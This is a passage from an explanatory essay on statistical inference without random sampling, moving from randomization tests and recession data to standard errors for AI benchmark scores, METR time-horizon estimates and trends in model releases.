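Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of treated and untreated cases, and n is the total. S₁² is the variance of the outcomes if all the cases were treated, S₀² is the variance if none were, and S_θ² is the variance of the treatment's effect from case to case. Researchers usually leave out the last term because they can't see both outcomes for the same case and so can't estimate it well. Leaving it out either makes the standard error too large or has no effect.

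This leaves the usual formula. If a lottery had decided which 20 American states set a high speed limit, the standard error of 1.15 from the earlier example would be a slightly cautious measure of uncertainty about the limit's effect in those 50 states, without assuming a hypothetical population. But states choose their own limits. Abadie and colleagues extend the method to situations where known characteristics affect the chance of treatment, but their results are approximations for large numbers of cases.

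The method assumes that the lottery was fair and that one province's limit does not affect deaths in another. Its conclusions apply to these six provinces in that year. Extending them to other countries requires a random sample of countries or an argument that those countries are similar to this one.

*What is a randomization test?* (Zhang and Zhao, 2022) reanalyses a trial in which six wards of a Melbourne hospital lost weekend services such as physiotherapy, one ward each month in random order. The test depends on that order having really been random. There were 720 possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/720. Patients tended to stay longer after the services ended. In an unadjusted comparison, about 8% of the orders gave a difference at least as large as the observed one. After adjusting for differences between wards, only 0.4% did.

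Zhang and Zhao then shuffled the patients' ward assignments, which nobody had randomised. The 90% interval for the increase in length of stay was 35% to 52% in the plain comparison and 4% to 21% in the adjusted one, so the two did not overlap. The wards had different specialties, so shuffling patients among them made little sense. The intervals based on the real lottery were wider but consistent with each other, from 9% shorter to 105% longer in the plain comparison and from 6% to 35% longer in the adjusted one.

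### Rearranging the data without a lottery

Since 1980, American recessions have tended to be shorter after long expansions. By the NBER's dates, the three longest expansions lasted 92, 120 and 128 months, and recessions of 8, 8 and 2 months followed. The three shorter expansions lasted 12, 58 and 73 months, and recessions of 16, 6 and 18 months followed. The recessions averaged 6.0 months after the longer expansions and 13.3 months after the shorter ones, a difference of 7.3 months.

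The arithmetic from the speed limit lottery also works here. Of the 20 ways to divide six recessions into two groups of three, three (15%) give a difference at least this large in the same direction. But nobody drew lots to decide which recessions would follow long expansions, so it is unclear what the 15% means.

Freedman and Lane (1983), in *A Nonstochastic Interpretation of Reported Significance Levels*, proposed reading such a figure as a description. On their reading, a p-value is the share of rearrangements of the data in which a pattern is at least as strong as in the original. A researcher can report it without claiming that chance produced the data. (This is the same Freedman who later criticised imaginary populations with Berk.)

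A companion report, *Significance Testing in a Nonstochastic Setting*, discusses admissions to a large graduate department at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973–74. The department accepted 54 of 191 men (28%) and 94 of 393 women (24%), and the usual test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.26. The data include every applicant, and nobody assigned sex at random. The test also compares the data with a department that admits people by chance. Everyone knew that the real department did not admit people this way, so rejecting that hypothesis would have taught them nothing.

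Freedman and Lane instead imagined dividing the same 584 applicants into two groups in every possible way. Most divisions, such as those made by handedness, by the first letter of a surname or on a whim, would have nothing to do with admissions. About a quarter of all divisions would show a stronger pattern than the division by sex, so the gap of four percentage points is not unusual. If only a tiny share had shown a stronger pattern, the investigators would have had reason to look further, through an experiment or a realistic model of how the department made decisions.

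This reading is coherent and suits the six recessions. Three of the 20 divisions show a gap as large as the real one, whatever caused the recessions. But the 15% is no reason to expect the next recession to follow the pattern.

Zhao, in *Discussion on (quasi-)randomization inference*, raised a similar objection in emails with the statistician Hyunseung Kang. Kang saw the rearrangements as a source of "control" numbers. For example, a researcher could judge whether a racial gap in hiring is unusual by comparing it with the gap between applicants with large and small feet. Zhao replied that anyone who draws practical conclusions from shuffling applicants' race has some model of race in mind, and first has to show that the model implied by the shuffling is reasonable, which is unnecessary with a real lottery. *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, which compares several ways of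 shuffling data, also rejects the purely descriptive reading and treats the p-value as a true probability under a model.

Freedman and Lane's other example suggests that Zhao was right. They asked whether the number of bathrooms helps to predict a house's price once an appraiser knows its taxes and living space. They predicted the prices of 28 sold houses in Erie, Pennsylvania, from taxes and living space alone, then considered shuffling the prediction errors among the houses. In about 10% of shuffles, bathrooms would seem to matter more than they did in the real data, so Freedman and Lane concluded that the equation did not need them. But the 10% describes only those 28 houses, and appraisers wanted to use the equation for houses that had not yet sold.

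### Checking whether a result is stable

Persons, Mills and Working rejected standard errors but still wanted to generalise from economic data, and Biddle describes the checks they used instead. Persons trusted a result more if it was similar in different parts of the period, if it agreed with results from other periods and circumstances, and if it fitted what economists knew from elsewhere. Mills thought biased samples and faulty measurement were more serious than sampling error, and recommended comparing successive samples and different parts of the same data.

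The pattern in recessions partly passes these checks. The six recessions that began between 1948 and 1973 averaged 9.7 months after the three longest expansions and 12.3 months after the three shortest. This 2.7-month difference is in the same direction as the later one but only a little over a third of its size. Outside knowledge also weakens the case for the pattern. The 2020 recession lasted only two months because businesses soon began to reopen after the first lockdowns, and that reopening had little to do with the 128-month expansion before the recession.

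Working gave an example of such checks in 1928, using a regression that explained the price of butter. He argued that a correlation is more likely to hold in new data if it reflects a real cause, and that economic theory can help identify causes. But economists rarely have data on all the causes, and missing ones can distort the estimated effects of the rest. Working combined theory with a test of whether the estimates were stable within the sample, and concluded that the estimates did not represent stable causes and effects.

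That was a useful warning that small standard errors would not have provided. But the method relies heavily on judgement, so two careful economists could disagree about the same regression. Working admitted that the method was hard to standardise and that each problem would tax an economist's mental powers "to the utmost".

A more mechanical check is to leave out one case at a time and repeat the calculation. The research group Epoch AI has used such checks on trends in AI progress. The results for the six recessions since 1980 are as follows.

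| Recession left out | Difference between the groups (months) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.3 |
| 1980 | 11.0 |
| 1981–82 | 6.0 |
| 1990–91 | 8.3 |
| 2001 | 8.3 |
| 2007–09 | 5.0 |
| 2020 | 5.3 |
| 1981–82 and 2007–09 | 0.0 |

No single recession accounts for the pattern, but it disappears when the two longest are both left out. Leaving out one case at a time can miss this, because each of the two long recessions keeps the average high when the other is gone. With six cases, leaving out each of the 15 possible pairs is also easy.

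The range from 5.0 to 11.0 shows how much the result depends on any one recession in the data. It is not a margin of error and does not show how far the next recession might depart from the pattern. Statisticians can use a method called the jackknife to turn such results into a standard error, but for a simple average it gives exactly the same answer as the usual formula. For the average length of the six recessions, the jackknife standard error is again 2.5 months, and the method still assumes that the recessions are independent draws.

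Stability checks can also miss real changes when cases are few. Burns and Mitchell's test on 15 cycles would usually have missed a lengthening of nearly a quarter, and comparing groups of three is even less likely to detect such a change. Finding instability is therefore more informative than finding stability.

### Predicting the next case

Berk and Freedman recommend testing a result on new data, for example by using records from one prison to predict which inmates in another will break the rules. An easier option is to build a model on one part of a large dataset and test it on the rest. This helps guard against mistaking luck for a pattern, but it cannot show that the result will hold elsewhere, because all the data come from the same study.

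Predicting an event before it happens is a stricter test. The forecaster has to say in advance exactly what will happen, by when and how to judge the result, and cannot adjust the claim to fit the outcome. The test does not require a population, but how much a correct prediction shows depends on how likely the event was anyway. In odds form,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the event if the claim is true)/(chance if it is false).

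Suppose someone uses the pattern in recessions to predict that the next one will last nine months or less. The current expansion began in April 2020 and, if it has not already ended, is longer than any of the three short ones since 1980. Four of the six recessions since 1948 that followed the longer expansions were this short, compared with five of all 12 recessions in that period. A correct prediction would therefore multiply the odds in favour of the pattern by (4/6)/(5/12), or 1.6. Someone who began with even odds would then give the pattern a 62% chance of being real. After a failed prediction, they would give it a 36% chance.

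A more specific prediction can be much more informative. Recessions have begun in about 1% of months since 1980, so a forecaster who names the month in which the next one will begin has about a 1% chance of being right by luck. If a working method would be right half the time, a correct prediction multiplies the odds that the method works by about 50, which raises an even chance to 98%. This assumes that only one forecaster tried. If 1,000 people each named a month at random, about ten would be right.

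These calculations still depend on a choice of comparable cases, because both the five in 12 and the 1% come from past recessions. A forecaster may also have to wait years for a single result.

### When one event is enough

Knowledge of causes can make a single case informative. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of a new compound can predict it for every other pure sample at the same pressure, because chemists know that the molecules are identical and that the melting point depends on them. Nobody understands recessions well enough to generalise from one this way. But the 2020 recession showed that output can collapse within weeks when governments close businesses, and economists can apply that to another lockdown without treating 2020 as a draw from a population. Hirschauer and colleagues accept that researchers can generalise through scientific argument when no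 random process justifies a p-value, as long as they do not present one as support.

One event can also refute a claim that something never happens. Many economists believed that interest rates could not fall below zero, because lenders would rather hold cash than pay someone to borrow from them. In July 2012 Denmark's central bank set the interest rate on its certificates of deposit at minus 0.2%, and commercial banks went on holding them. This refuted the claim without any need for a standard error.

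The strength of a refutation depends on the evidence that the event happened and that the claim ruled it out. The yield curve's failure after 2022 refuted the claim that a recession always follows an inversion within 17 months, but not the claim that one usually does. The Danish case also refuted only part of the reasoning about cash. The rate of minus 0.2% showed that the limit was below zero, but not how far below. Storing and insuring large amounts of cash costs money, so banks may accept a slightly negative rate and still refuse a very negative one.

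## Benchmark questions as a sample of questions

An AI benchmark is a fixed list of questions with a way of marking the answers. An evaluator puts each question to an AI model, marks the answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and reports the average as the model's score. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly scores 60%.

If the evaluator repeats the test, the score usually changes a little, because language models generate text partly at random. A model might answer the same question correctly in seven runs out of ten. The score would also change if the benchmark had contained different questions. A standard error can cover only the variation between runs or also the variation from the choice of questions, and evaluators often do not say which.

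### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named the two targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3). The report defines benchmark accuracy as the expected share of correct answers on the fixed questions of one test, and generalized accuracy as the expected share over a wider population of similar questions.

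The study covered 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). The average score is a reasonable estimate of both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the margins of error differ. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, the intervals on GPQA-Diamond are wider for generalized accuracy because they allow for the choice of questions. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, in which case an evaluator could be confident that one is better at the questions on the test, but not that it would do better on a new set.

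Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had already proposed treating benchmark questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen population of questions. Suppose a model has a chance x of answering a particular question correctly. This chance is near 1 for easy questions and near 0 for hard ones. In a single run, the mark for that question has a variance of x(1 − x). If the evaluator runs each of n questions K times, the variance of the overall score is

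(V + W/K)/n,

where V is the variance of x from question to question and W is the average of x(1 − x), which measures the variation between runs of the same question. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so V drops out and the variance is W/(Kn).

Take a test of 100 questions whose difficulty is evenly spread, so that every value of x from 0 to 1 is equally common. V is then 1/12, and W is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With one run of each question, the standard error for generalized accuracy is

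√((1/12 + 1/6)/100) = 0.050,

or 5.0 percentage points. For benchmark accuracy it is √((1/6)/100), or 4.1 points.

| Questions | Runs of each | Standard error, generalized accuracy (points) | Standard error, benchmark accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Extra runs on these 100 questions can bring the error in benchmark accuracy arbitrarily close to zero, but they cannot bring the error in generalized accuracy below 2.9 points. An evaluator who can collect 1,000 answers learns much more about generalized accuracy by running 1,000 different questions once than by running 100 questions ten times.

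Evaluators can also make a model give its most likely answer every time, but Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise. On a test of true-or-false questions, this makes every x either 0 or 1, which triples V from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error for benchmark accuracy falls to zero, as in any complete count, but the standard error for generalized accuracy stays at 5.0 points no matter how many times the evaluator repeats the test. The model also no longer behaves as it would in normal use.

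### Comparing two models

Suppose one model scores 55% and another 50% on the same 100 questions, with ten runs each and roughly the spread of difficulty described above. For benchmark accuracy, the standard error of the difference is √(1.3² + 1.3²), or about 1.8 points, so the gap is 2.7 standard errors. For generalized accuracy, treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 4.5 points, so the gap is 1.1 standard errors.

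The scores are not independent, though, because both models answered the same questions. If they find the same questions hard, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference. Miller therefore subtracts 2C/n from the variance of the difference, where C is the covariance between the two models' chances of success. If the correlation between those chances is 0.5, the standard error falls from 4.5 points to 3.4 and the gap is still not significant. At 0.9, it falls to 2.2 and the gap becomes significant. Two models from the same company may well be that similar, so evaluators should calculate the correlation instead of guessing it.

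Related questions, by contrast, make the standard error too small if they are treated as independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. For one of Anthropic's models, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points when treating each passage as a single draw. The 9,622 questions were therefore about as informative as 1,000 unrelated ones. MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and the same correction raised its standard error from 0.86 points to 1.62. Someone who only wants to know accuracy on the benchmark itself can ignore this problem, since the passages are part of the fixed test.

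Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. The method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it needs more assumptions.

The method also separates V from W. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and the other with questions about whether arguments are valid. NIST reports that the models' success on the table problems varied less from run to run than on the validity questions, but more from problem to problem. Extra runs on the table problems therefore add little information about generalized accuracy, and an evaluator would do better to write more questions.

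### Did anyone draw the questions?

Miller's calculation assumes an unspecified population of questions. Nobody has a list of all possible science questions to pick from at random. Benchmark authors write or collect questions, then throw some away.

*Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of about 300 problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped to create. Some of its 23 categories contain fewer than three problems. The category sizes presumably depend more on who took part and what they submitted than on how often such problems arise in mathematics. METR mostly makes tasks that current AI models cannot do but that models might manage in one or two years, and acknowledges that this could bias the selection.

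Such filtering can change a score by much more than the standard error. Return to the population of evenly spread difficulty, on which a model's true accuracy is 50%. Suppose the authors try each candidate question once on this model and keep only the questions it gets wrong. Its expected score on those that remain is

(average of x(1 − x))/(average of 1 − x) = (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3.

The model would score about 33% on a benchmark of 100 such questions, with a standard error of less than 5 points. Another model that is just as good overall, but does poorly on unrelated questions, would still score 50%, so the benchmark would show a 17-point gap between two equally good models.

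Defenders of the standard error can define the population as the questions that the same authors would have written and kept if they had built the benchmark again. This appeals to a mechanism of Haavelmo's kind, but one that is easier to test than a mechanism for recessions, because the authors can write another batch and see whether the scores change as much as the standard error implies. A few benchmarks, such as LiveBench, replace their questions often enough to make this test practical.

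But most people who read a benchmark score want to know how the model will do on their own work. They have to judge whether their questions are exchangeable with those on the test, and the question writers may not be able to help much. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models. So question writers who try to cover a sensible range of difficulty may not know what range they have covered for AI.

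### Better formulas for small tests

Many new benchmarks are small because expert questions are expensive. One set of 510 annotated contracts cost an estimated $2 million. Bowyer and colleagues argue that evaluators should not use the standard 95% interval on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

They tested the intervals by simulation. They picked 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in total. Because they knew the true accuracy behind every test, they could count how often the intervals contained it. On tests of 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on shorter tests.

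The standard interval can also be absurd. If a model answers 19 of 20 questions correctly, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. If it answers all 20 correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Wilson's interval contains every possible true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that accuracy instead of from the observed score. It gives 76% to 99% for 19 correct answers out of 20, and 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20. Both methods performed well in the simulations. Miller's correction for related groups of questions was also unreliable on small tests.

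Evaluators should use these methods, which take a line or two of code. But in the simulations, every question was an independent draw, as Student's cards were. Wilson's formula corrects for a small number of draws, but not for the lack of a population from which the questions were drawn. In the filtering example, a model with a true accuracy of 50% scores about 33% on 100 questions. The standard interval is 24% to 42% and Wilson's is 25% to 43%, so neither contains the true accuracy.

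### Intervals for a fixed benchmark

Estimating a model's performance on one particular test does not require treating the questions as a sample from a population. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, uses repeated runs to construct intervals for quantities such as the share of problems that a model solves at least half the time. The coverage guarantee holds for any fixed set of problems, however they were chosen, provided that the runs are independent.

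These intervals do not count differences in difficulty as noise. Suppose a model always solves half the problems on a test and never solves the rest. It will score 50% every time, so the standard error for benchmark accuracy is zero, but the usual formula gives 5 percentage points for a test of 100 problems. Real benchmarks can be close to this extreme. For a distribution of difficulty fitted to real data, with 128 runs of each problem, Ye found that the variance of benchmark accuracy was typically about 6% of what the usual formula gives.

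Ye also cites a study of repeated coding tests in which evaluators had lumped all the runs together. The resulting intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as they should have been for new ones. In the example of 100 questions and ten runs, treating the 1,000 answers as separate questions has a similar effect. It gives a standard error of 1.6 points, which is slightly more than the 1.3 points for benchmark accuracy and half the 3.2 points for generalized accuracy.

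Some facts about a fixed benchmark remain uncertain even after many runs. Ye can calculate only a lower limit on the share of problems a model could ever solve. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem in each run, it will fail all 128 runs about 28% of the time, so those failures don't show that the model can't solve the problem. Ye's method is also a poor choice for generalized accuracy, where its intervals were about twice as wide as those from an existing approximate method.

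### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. If the pairs are independent, the standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40/92) ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 points. Random guessing would score 50%, so the result is about two standard errors better than guessing.

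That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Fable 5 was the best of 19 models. If 19 models had each guessed at random, once per pair and independently of one another, there would be about a one in two chance that at least one scored 60%. Luck is a less likely explanation than this suggests, because Baig and colleagues averaged each score over two versions of the instructions, which reduces some of the random variation, and because Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason. The other 18 models all scored within two standard errors of 50%, so their results are consistent with guessing.

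The pairs are not independent either. Baig and colleagues built them from 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs, so each pair shares a proposal with at least five others on average. A model that overrates one weak proposal may get several pairs wrong. If results for pairs that share a proposal had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error for new proposals would be at least 7 points instead of 5.

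It is also unclear which other pairs these 92 represent. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, wrote every proposal in response to a research question. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in twos and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often a proposal could appear, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs.

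The filters were sensible, because the researchers' initial preferences agreed with one another only 53% of the time. By the end, Baig and colleagues estimated that another expert would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. But research funders have to compare close proposals as well as obviously unequal ones, and the standard error applies, at best, to other pairs that would have passed the same filters.

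The score also depends on the mix of pairs. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, it agreed with them on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, and it would have scored about 46% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each kind. Baig and colleagues think models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its question, which they had asked the researchers not to focus on.

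### The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so its upper end was 11 times its lower end. At METR's recent doubling time of 89 days, AI models' time horizons would take about ten months to grow by that factor.

The model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits the curve

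p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because p is ½ when t equals h. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

The curve is fairly flat, which makes the horizon hard to measure. METR's results for the later Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6. With that slope and a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a model would succeed on 72% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks. If its success rate on tasks near the horizon were 55% instead of 50%, the horizon would rise to about 6 hours 45 minutes. An error of 5 points would not be unusual on a test of 100 questions.

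To calculate the interval, METR resamples its data many times. It picks task families at random, allowing the same one to come up more than once, then does the same for the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task. It fits the curve again each time and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the horizons. METR had few tasks longer than two hours, so some resampled sets contained very little evidence of what the model could not do, which is probably why the upper end is so high.

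The interval leaves out several other sources of error. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made its curves too shallow, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's estimates of task length are also uncertain. It found that about 80% of them were within a factor of four of the true length, and that allowing for the errors might reduce the horizons of the best models by around 30%. Both effects are small compared with the interval for Claude Opus 4.5.

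### Which tasks the horizon is about

In January 2026, METR acknowledged that the distribution it draws tasks from is "not super well-defined", so reasonable people could extend the measure to much longer tasks in different ways. For example, its tasks are all self-contained, whereas most projects that take a person months involve working with others. In March, METR called the task distribution the main source of uncertainty and treated that uncertainty as already included in the intervals.

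Redrawing the tasks shows the effect of having more or fewer tasks of the kinds METR already has, but it cannot add a kind of task that METR never made. The effect it does show can be large. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on the full set, but only 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR had made public. Most of the difference came from a handful of AI research tasks.

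Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 reanalysis of METR's data covered 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They formally define a time horizon using tasks drawn at random from some distribution, so the same model could have a different horizon under a different distribution.

They also questioned the shape of METR's curve. METR assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten makes it harder by the same amount whether the task takes 3 minutes or 3 hours. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly increases between about 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their estimates predicted results on held-out families of tasks better than a version of METR's method that uses the same slope for every AI model.

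The new curve matters most for models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their revised horizons fall outside METR's original intervals. For the strongest models, the new curve nearly coincides with the single-slope version, and the choice of slope has more effect. Using a single slope, which METR had found predicted unseen tasks best, would lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over 8.

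Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also suggests that METR would gain little from repeating each task more often. In 83% of cases, an AI model's attempts at a task were all successes or all failures. That figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the length of the task. Success depends largely on the particular task, so METR would learn more by adding tasks.

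They list as a condition for a time horizon to be meaningful that METR's tasks represent real work, but they assume this rather than test it. METR has found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at and using a computer screen than for software tasks. A horizon 40 times shorter than Claude Opus 4.5's would be about seven minutes, far below the lower end of that model's interval.

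## Model releases as a sample of progress

The trend in METR's chart is a line through the time horizons of successive AI models. METR's interval for that trend reflects how the line might vary with a different set of tasks, but it treats the models as fixed. A different set of models might also have produced a different line, and an interval that includes this variation requires some account of the process that produced the models.

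### Six releases and a line

A frontier release is a model that scores higher at its release than every earlier model. In these invented figures, one appears every four months. The first model has a time horizon of one minute, so the base-2 logarithm of its horizon in minutes is 0. Each increase of 1 in the logarithm means the horizon has doubled.

| Month | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
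| Logarithm of the time horizon | 0 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 5.2 |

With x for the month and y for the logarithm, the slope of the best-fitting line is

Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ)/Σ(x − x̄)² = 69.8/280 ≈ 0.249

doublings per month, or one doubling every 4.0 months. The points lie close to the line. Their standard deviation around it is 0.26 doublings, or about 20% of a model's horizon. The standard error of the slope is therefore 0.26/√280, or 0.0155. Student's distribution gives a multiplier of 2.78 for six points and a fitted line, so the 95% interval for the slope runs from 0.206 to 0.292. In terms of doubling time, this is 3.4 to 4.8 months.

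Without the last release, the doubling time is 4.3 months and the interval widens to 3.4–5.8. The result is fairly stable for so few points, but the six models were not sampled from a larger population, so it is unclear what the interval describes.

### Looking for a population of models

Frontier releases are not a random sample of all released models, since they are the best models of their time. If the question is only about the frontier so far, the six releases are the whole population, and the line describes them with no sampling error.

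METR's list of measured models is incomplete, and the gaps are not random. On its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns readers not to treat the page as a full record of the most capable models. METR has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that help it assess the risks of autonomous AI. The page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, and some had been far behind the frontier when they were released. A standard error that assumes models are missing at random therefore does not apply to this list.

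Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, doubts that language models form a population in the statistical sense. Kearns was discussing factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities behind many test scores. Psychologists apply it to samples of people, whereas the available language models may be only those that did well in companies' internal tests. The set of available models also changes much faster than human abilities do, and developers choose a model's size, which strongly affects most of its scores.

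Rapid change is a reason not to treat models from 2023 and 2026 as draws from one distribution. It is not a reason to avoid fitting a trend, which is meant to measure change. The point about size is harder to answer. According to Kearns, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown tenfold about every 1.2 years since 2017. A line through their scores therefore reflects spending decisions as well as the passage of time, and it could bend if companies stopped increasing their spending.

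Another candidate is the population of models that companies might have released. Companies train more models than they release, and other choices of design or training data would have produced still more. This population comes closer to capturing the idea that progress could have gone differently. But outsiders cannot observe most of the unreleased models, and nobody can observe models that were never trained, so estimating how much the population varies requires a theory of how companies develop AI.

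The remaining candidate is a set of random deviations around a stable trend. On this view, AI progress has an underlying pace, and each release lands somewhat above or below the line. It is Haavelmo's reply applied to AI, and the interval of 3.4 to 4.8 months only makes sense on this view. The interval assumes that:

- the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a straight line;
- one release's deviation from the line says nothing about the next one's;
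- deviations are roughly normal and have the same typical size throughout;
- a model's deviation does not affect whether or when it enters the data;
- errors in the tasks do not tilt the line.

A forecaster who extends the line also assumes that the pace will stay the same.

### Why frontier releases are not independent draws

Each frontier release sets a new record, so the scores of successive releases can only rise. In the invented data, the model at month 8 scored 1.7. If it had scored below 1.2, it would not have counted as a frontier release or appeared in the table.

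Measurement error would make record horizons rise even if AI had stopped improving. Suppose companies released 32 equally capable models, and this error gave their measured horizons a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings. On average, about four of the 32 would set a record, counting the first, and the highest would be about 0.6 doublings above the first, so a line through the records would slope upwards. This effect is small compared with the 5.2 doublings in the table, but it could matter for a short or slow trend.

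Companies also decide when to release a model. If the company behind the last model in the table had spent two more months on safety testing, the same model would have appeared at month 22, and the doubling time would have been 4.3 months instead of 4.0.

Developers also reuse training data, methods and sometimes most of a previous model, so an advance in one release usually carries over to the next. Kearns describes a study by Ilić and Gignac that began with 3,862 models on a public leaderboard and kept 591, partly to remove redundant ones. Counting every variant of a model as a separate case would make the standard error much too small.

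If each release starts from the previous one, the steps between releases are a better unit than deviations from a line. The five steps in the invented data are 1.2, 0.5, 1.4, 0.6 and 1.5 doublings. They average 1.04 doublings per four months, with a standard deviation of 0.46, so the standard error is 0.46/√5, or 0.21. This gives a doubling time of 3.8 months with a 95% interval of 2.5 to 8.6.

The estimate has barely changed, but the interval is more than four times as wide. Large and small steps alternate in this example, which fits independent deviations around a line better than it fits independent steps. Still, five steps are too few to show which assumption is right, and the choice between them affects the interval more than adding or removing a release does.

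Finally, every model attempts the same tasks. This sometimes helps, because if the tasks make all six logarithms too high by 0.5, the slope does not change. But if METR overestimates how long the longest tasks take people, the horizons of the newest models will be too high and the line too steep. Testing more models on the same tasks would not reduce that error.

### METR's doubling times since 2025

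METR's revision of its tasks shows how much shared tasks can matter. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. The table gives the doubling times before and after the revision, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Models released | Original tasks (days) | Revised tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
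| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The long-term trend did not change, although METR had to reuse the old estimates for the three earliest models. The trend since 2023 became about 20% faster. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR believes the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

The revised figure of 131 days is barely inside the original interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval was meant to show how much the figure might change with an entirely new set of tasks, but METR kept most of the old ones. The two trends also used slightly different sets of models, so the tasks may not explain the whole change. Even so, the interval was probably too narrow to reflect how much the choice of tasks could affect the trend.

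METR's early claim that progress had sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, rested on six data points, and the evidence remained unsettled for a while. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Models released later that year strengthened the case for a faster pace. In METR's January 2026 update, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the original tasks, within the range METR first claimed.

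Six points could not have ruled out a temporary burst of progress. The later models are better evidence because they came out after METR made the claim, although the figures of 109 and 89 days still include the models on which METR based it.

METR's tasks have since become too easy for the best models, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian's copy of the chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure, and supplemented time horizons with an index called MCI.

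### Other curves through the same points

The straight line is an assumption, and Ge, Bastani and Bastani challenged it in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models released between 2019 and November 2025. Such a curve grows almost exponentially at first, begins to slow at its inflection point, and eventually levels off. They placed the inflection point on 6 June 2025.

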